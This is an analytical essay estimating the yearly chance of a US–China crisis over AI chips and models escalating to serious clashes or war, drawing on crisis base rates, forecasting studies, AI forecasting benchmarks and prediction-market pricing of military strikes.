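None of the two governments' disputes over chips, minerals and AI models became a crisis in the four years after October 2022. The observed rate is therefore zero, but four years is too short a period to justify a forecast of zero. Laplace's rule of succession deals with this by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a crisis and one without:

yearly chance = (crises + 1) / (years + 2) = 1/6 ≈ 17 percent

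The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, adds only one imaginary year and splits it evenly between the two outcomes:

yearly chance = (crises + 0.5) / (years + 1) = 0.5/5 = 10 percent

With no record, both methods would give 50 percent, and four years without a crisis do not lower that estimate very far. In 2022, few people would have put the chance of a crisis over chips within a year at 50 percent, so both methods' current estimates are probably too high.

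The answer also depends on which record the forecaster uses. If memoirs later show that one government expected fighting during the rare-earth dispute of 2025, the count of crises rises from zero to one. By contrast, Western controls on technology sales to the Soviet bloc lasted about 41 years and apparently never caused a crisis in the ICB sense.

| Record | Crises | Years | Laplace | Jeffreys |
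|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China disputes since October 2022 | 0 | 4 | 17% | 10% |
| The same, with the rare-earth dispute as a crisis | 1 | 4 | 33% | 30% |
| The same four years plus the Cold War controls | 0 | 45 | 2% | 1% |

The Cold War years provide good evidence about disputes over supplies, but little about a sudden breakthrough in a rival's laboratory. Weighting the first and third rows equally gives a yearly chance of a crisis of about 6 to 9 percent.

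### The chance that it escalates

For a crisis that begins with a verbal, political or economic act, the starting point is the 23 percent rate. The forecaster then has to allow for the stakes. Crises in which leaders saw a threat to their state's existence escalated 69 percent of the time, and all crises 42 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is the odds at the first rate divided by the odds at the second:

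(0.69/0.31) / (0.42/0.58) = 2.226 / 0.724 ≈ 3.07

This matches the usual definition of the ratio. About 15 percent of all crises were existential, with the share at roughly a quarter among crises that escalated and 8 percent among those that did not.

A 23 percent chance equals odds of 0.23/0.77, or 0.299. Multiplying those odds by 3.07 gives 0.92, or a chance of about 48 percent.

Multiplying the Jeffreys estimate by the unadjusted rate (10 percent × 23 percent) gives the lowest forecast, about 2 percent a year. Multiplying Laplace's estimate by the adjusted rate (17 percent × 48 percent) gives the highest, about 8 percent.

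### Why the ratios do not simply stack

The 48 percent figure applies only if some government involved believes its existence is at stake. With lesser stakes, the chance of escalation by the same method is about 20 percent. Nobody can know which figure will apply to a crisis that has not begun, so a forecast for next year should average the two, weighted by how likely each kind of crisis is.

The weight depends on what one expects of AI. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes three views that shape the policy debate. The first is that today's AI is overhyped, the second that it is a powerful but manageable technology, comparable to electricity, and the third that it may lead to autonomous systems that people can't control. Leaders who held either of the first two views would have little reason to see a rival's AI as a threat to their country's existence. The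 federation recommends policies that would work in any of these futures instead of predicting one, so the weight is the forecaster's own judgment.

The ratio of 3 is also too high for a crisis that begins peacefully, because existential stakes and violent openings tend to occur together. Suppose three-quarters of existential crises opened with violence, compared with half of all crises. The violent openings alone would raise the escalation rate of existential crises to about 51 percent, and the stakes would explain only the rise from 51 to 69 percent. That would reduce the ratio to about 2.1 and the chance of escalation from 48 to 39 percent.

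Including the arms-race ratio of 2.8 would be a clearer mistake. Multiplying the odds by it would raise the chance of escalation from 48 to 72 percent, but Miller's ratio is for wars with at least 1,000 deaths, and the forecast is for serious clashes or war. A forecaster can't simply apply the ratio to the chance of war either. About 40 percent of the crises that escalated became full-scale wars, so a crisis with a 23 percent chance of escalating has about a 9 percent chance of war. Multiplying those odds by 2.8 gives 22 percent. War would then account for almost all of the 23 percent, although most past crises that escalated stopped at serious clashes. The total would have to rise too, and no study shows by how much.

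Nuclear weapons probably lower the chance of escalation, but the record is too short to estimate by how much, so halving the odds in the last row of the table is a guess. The table includes decimals only to show how the forecast changes.

| Assumption about escalation | Chance of escalation | Yearly forecast with Jeffreys (10%) | Yearly forecast with Laplace (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of trigger only | 23% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
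| Leaders see a threat to their state's existence | 48% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| The same, corrected for violent openings | 39% | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| One chance in four of existential stakes, corrected | 24% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Existential stakes and the arms-race ratio (a mistake) | 72% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Type of trigger only, odds halved for nuclear weapons | 13% | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The stakes raise the forecast only from 23 to 24 percent unless the forecaster is fairly sure that leaders would see the crisis as existential.

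The estimate of how often crises begin matters much more. With the chance of escalation fixed at 23 percent, the yearly forecast is about 0.3 to 0.5 percent if the record includes the Cold War controls, 1.3 to 2.2 percent if each record gets half the weight, and 7 to 8 percent if the rare-earth dispute was a crisis. The highest of these forecasts is about 30 times the lowest, compared with about nine times for the forecasts in the table, including the mistaken one.

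### If the crisis begins with a strike

For a crisis that begins with a missile strike on a data center, the starting rate is 61 percent. It is safer to leave that rate alone, or to lower it if the question is about fighting beyond the first strike. Applying the full ratio for existential stakes would raise the rate to 83 percent, but the ratio and the starting rate overlap even more here, because the 61 percent already counts violent openings.

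Laplace's rule works badly for estimating how often such a crisis begins, because the result depends on how finely the forecaster divides the question. No US–China crisis over AI has begun with a strike, so the rule again gives 17 percent a year. Adding the 17 percent for peaceful openings would make a crisis of either kind about twice as likely as the rule implies when it counts all crises together.

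The record is longer if it starts in 1964, when China tested its first nuclear weapon. In the 62 years since then, neither China nor the United States has deliberately bombed the other's homeland. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 1.6 percent yearly chance of such an attack, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.8 percent. Multiplying these rates by 61 percent adds between 0.5 and 1 percentage point to the yearly forecast. This is probably too high because the rates cover strikes for any reason, but they leave out attacks on American data centers in other countries, which might be more tempting targets.

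### How far apart the experts are

Published forecasts could in principle provide a check on this arithmetic, but experts disagree enormously about escalation. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, describe three workshops that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organization, held in 2024. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country experts and professional forecasters. Each workshop covered one possible opponent of the United States: North Korea, Russia or China.

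Participants read four scenarios set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths. They then estimated the chance that the crisis would go from each of these thresholds to the next:

- 100 more deaths
- a nuclear alert by the opponent
- the opponent's use of a nuclear weapon in the region
- American nuclear use
- a nuclear attack on a US state

They could also add a probability for skipping thresholds.

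For one scenario involving China, participants' estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's estimates implied a wait of about eleven seconds for such an attack, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Much of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. A participant who gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance gets one in 100,000, and one who gives each step 1 percent gets one in ten billion. If one person's estimate is three times another's at every step, their forecasts differ by a factor of nine after two steps and 243 after five, which is a good reason to keep the number of steps small.

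The participants also disagreed about the path a crisis would take. In discussion, most said that it was very hard to know how a crisis would unfold. Yet their estimates implied that, if a crisis ended in an attack on a US state, there was a 70 to 75 percent chance that it would follow the path they thought most likely, out of sixteen. In every scenario, they picked between five and eight different paths as the most likely. In one scenario involving North Korea, one participant was almost certain that such an attack, if it came, would follow directly from the initial crisis, while another was certain that it would come only after the crisis had crossed every other threshold in order.

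Expertise made no difference to the estimates, but nuclear specialists expected a conflict to be over quickly, while forecasters expected a slower one. Most forecasters said they would have given lower probabilities if the question had had a one-year limit.

Kwong and colleagues criticize their own design. Participants had to estimate the chance of each step to the next threshold but not of jumps past a threshold, which may have favoured orderly escalation. Each workshop also studied a different country, so differences between the groups may reflect the participants or the scenarios. The study also starts after people have died, so its results cannot be compared directly with the chance that a dispute over chips turns violent.

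The same problem appears outside workshops. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear strike on London in the next month, and their answers ranged from 2 in 10,000 to 5 in 100 billion. That autumn, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies put the chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew from the city first, so the estimate could not be tested. It still mattered, because fear of nuclear use was one reason Washington hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

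Kwong and colleagues recommend giving such probabilities to one significant figure at most, along with the range of individual estimates. By that standard, the worked forecast is about 2 percent, and the decimals in the table are not meaningful.

### How accurate forecasters are

Forecasters do much better when the outcomes they predict are more frequent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

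Longer-range forecasts are harder to assess because their outcomes take longer to be known. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues assessed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Knowing a subject well may therefore help with some security questions and not others.

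If the true yearly chance of war is 2 percent, the probability of ten years without one is about 82 percent. If the yearly chance is 8 percent, that probability is about 43 percent. A decade without war would therefore favour the lower forecast by a ratio of only about 1.9, so with wars this rare, we will not soon learn from experience which end of the worked range is right.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment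 sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the comparison, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

The benchmark takes some of its questions from prediction markets and other forecasting sites, and gives forecasters the current price or crowd forecast. Dominus (2026, *The Copier Line*) counted 527 forecasters by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price or forecast they were given, and none did reliably better. So a forecaster estimating whether one state will strike another next month should probably start from the price in a busy market, though no such price is available for an AI-related crisis.

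Language models can also give much the same forecast whatever the case. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports a test of two older models on whether conflicts in various countries would escalate. Without news reports, Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little coverage, although only 53 escalated. GPT-4o missed every escalation in the four countries with the most coverage. Newer systems are much better at forecasting in general. Still, before relying on one, it is worth checking whether its forecasts differ between past disputes that escalated and those that did not.

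### Prediction markets on war

The best evidence on how early market prices predict strikes, ceasefires and invasions comes from Polymarket, where traders have bet on many of them. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, identified 208 past geopolitical events that were unscheduled. For each, they checked the price of the most heavily traded contract before the first public report. One day before the report, the price was at least 50 cents for 56 percent of the events whose contracts were trading, compared with all 51 of the central-bank decisions they used as a comparison.

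The markets gave less warning of violence than of diplomacy. A day before the first report, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls but only 32 cents for military strikes.

This does not prove that the prices were wrong. If 100 possible strikes were each priced at 32 cents and 32 of them happened, the market would be perfectly calibrated, even though it never put the chance of any strike above 50 percent. But a price below 50 cents is no reassurance. Polymarket has reported that its prices were right 90.4 percent of the time a month before resolution, counting a price as right if it was on the correct side of 50 cents. Since 74 percent of its yes-or-no markets resolved "no", a trader who always bet "no" could score fairly well by that measure.

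Market prices were especially poor forecasts of timing. A week before the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that day cost 20 cents, one on a strike by 31 March cost 63 cents, and one on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. These prices imply a 20 percent chance of a strike by 28 February, 43 percent in March, 12 percent from April to December, and 25 percent of no strike that year. Traders thought a strike was likely but expected it later. In mid-January they had expected one too soon, and a contract on a strike by the end of that month reached 78 cents.

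Fan and colleagues compared 338 such sets of contracts, each set covering one event with different deadlines. Only about one-eighth of the information in the prices was about when the event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would.

Reading all the deadlines together gives more accurate warnings than reading one contract. When the full set implied at least a 50 percent chance of an event within seven days, the event followed 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 24.1 percent for a single contract. But the full set gave warning of only 19 percent of the events, compared with 44 percent for the single contract. Someone planning an evacuation might prefer the single contract despite its false alarms, while a forecaster trying to be accurate should use the full set.

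Some traders seem to know about attacks beforehand. *Why did Polymarket trading surge an hour before the Iran war started?* (Overton, 2026) reports that betting jumped shortly before the February strikes and that newly created accounts profited. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) describes accounts that won 98 percent of their bets on the war. *ForesightFlow* (2026) also lists the American operation in Venezuela in January among the documented insider cases.

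Insiders could in theory make prices more useful, because their bets move the price toward the truth. But they seem to bet late, and a government gains little from an hour's notice. Fan and colleagues found that recent purchases by new accounts, large accounts or accounts with a good record on timing did not improve predictions beyond what the price already showed. *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (Oyer, 2026) reports that Congress and the federal regulator are considering tougher rules.

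Markets also tend to misprice unlikely events in the distant future, such as a war over AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that, long before a contract resolves, prices tend to be too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Even a week ahead, a political contract priced at 70 cents corresponds to a true chance of about 83 percent. If the same correction applied to unlikely events, a price of 10 cents would mean a chance of about 2 percent.

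*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains one reason the price of an unlikely, distant event can stay too high. If a contract on a war within five years costs 5 cents, a trader who is sure there will be no war has to tie up 95 cents to earn 5. That is a return of about 1 percent a year, and a savings account might pay more, so few people will make the bet. Polymarket and Kalshi now pay interest on some positions, which reduces the problem, but stocks may still be more attractive.

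### Published forecasts and the worked range

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of an AI-related crisis between states. The Manifold market *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* gave a 7 percent chance, but it used play money and had very little trading. It would also count a bombing by terrorists or one during an existing war.

Forecasts of wider events are more useful. In Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic*, a question on a public forecasting site, 79 people gave a combined estimate of 44.5 percent in early 2025 that fighting between the two countries would kill at least 100 people before 2050. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 2.3 percent a year:

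1 − (1 − 0.445)^(1/25) ≈ 0.023

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) shows a crowd estimate of a 1 percent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island of Taiwan in the six months from December 2025, or about 2 percent a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Most respondents thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems that use AI. A war over chips would count only if AI had driven the harm.

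| Forecast | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | A US–China crisis over AI begins peacefully and reaches serious clashes or war | 2–8% |
| Metaculus | US–China fighting kills at least 100 people, for any reason | 2.3% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | China invades, blockades or attacks Taiwan's main island | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 3.9% |

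Compared with these numbers, the upper end of the worked range looks much too high. At 8 percent a year, the chance of serious fighting between the United States and China over AI alone would reach about 88 percent by 2050, twice the chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to fighting over any issue. Serious clashes may kill fewer than 100 people, but this difference in definitions can explain only part of the gap.

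Even the lower end leaves almost no room for other causes of war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that AI forecasts usually assume a war over Taiwan would be mostly about AI, and argues that one could well start before either government is convinced of AGI's importance. If a quarter of the Metaculus risk came from disputes over AI, the chance of a war over AI would be about 0.6 percent a year.

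Crowd forecasts could also be wrong. The Metaculus estimate is nearly two years old, and a constant yearly risk would be misleading if the danger were concentrated in the few years when one country seemed about to gain a decisive lead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median estimate of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 percent if AI progress was slow and 5 percent if it was rapid.

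About 1 percent a year is a reasonable compromise between the crowd's 0.6 percent and the 1.3 to 2.2 percent from the calculation that gives the Cold War controls half the weight. Once a crisis begins, the forecast should rise to about 23 percent.
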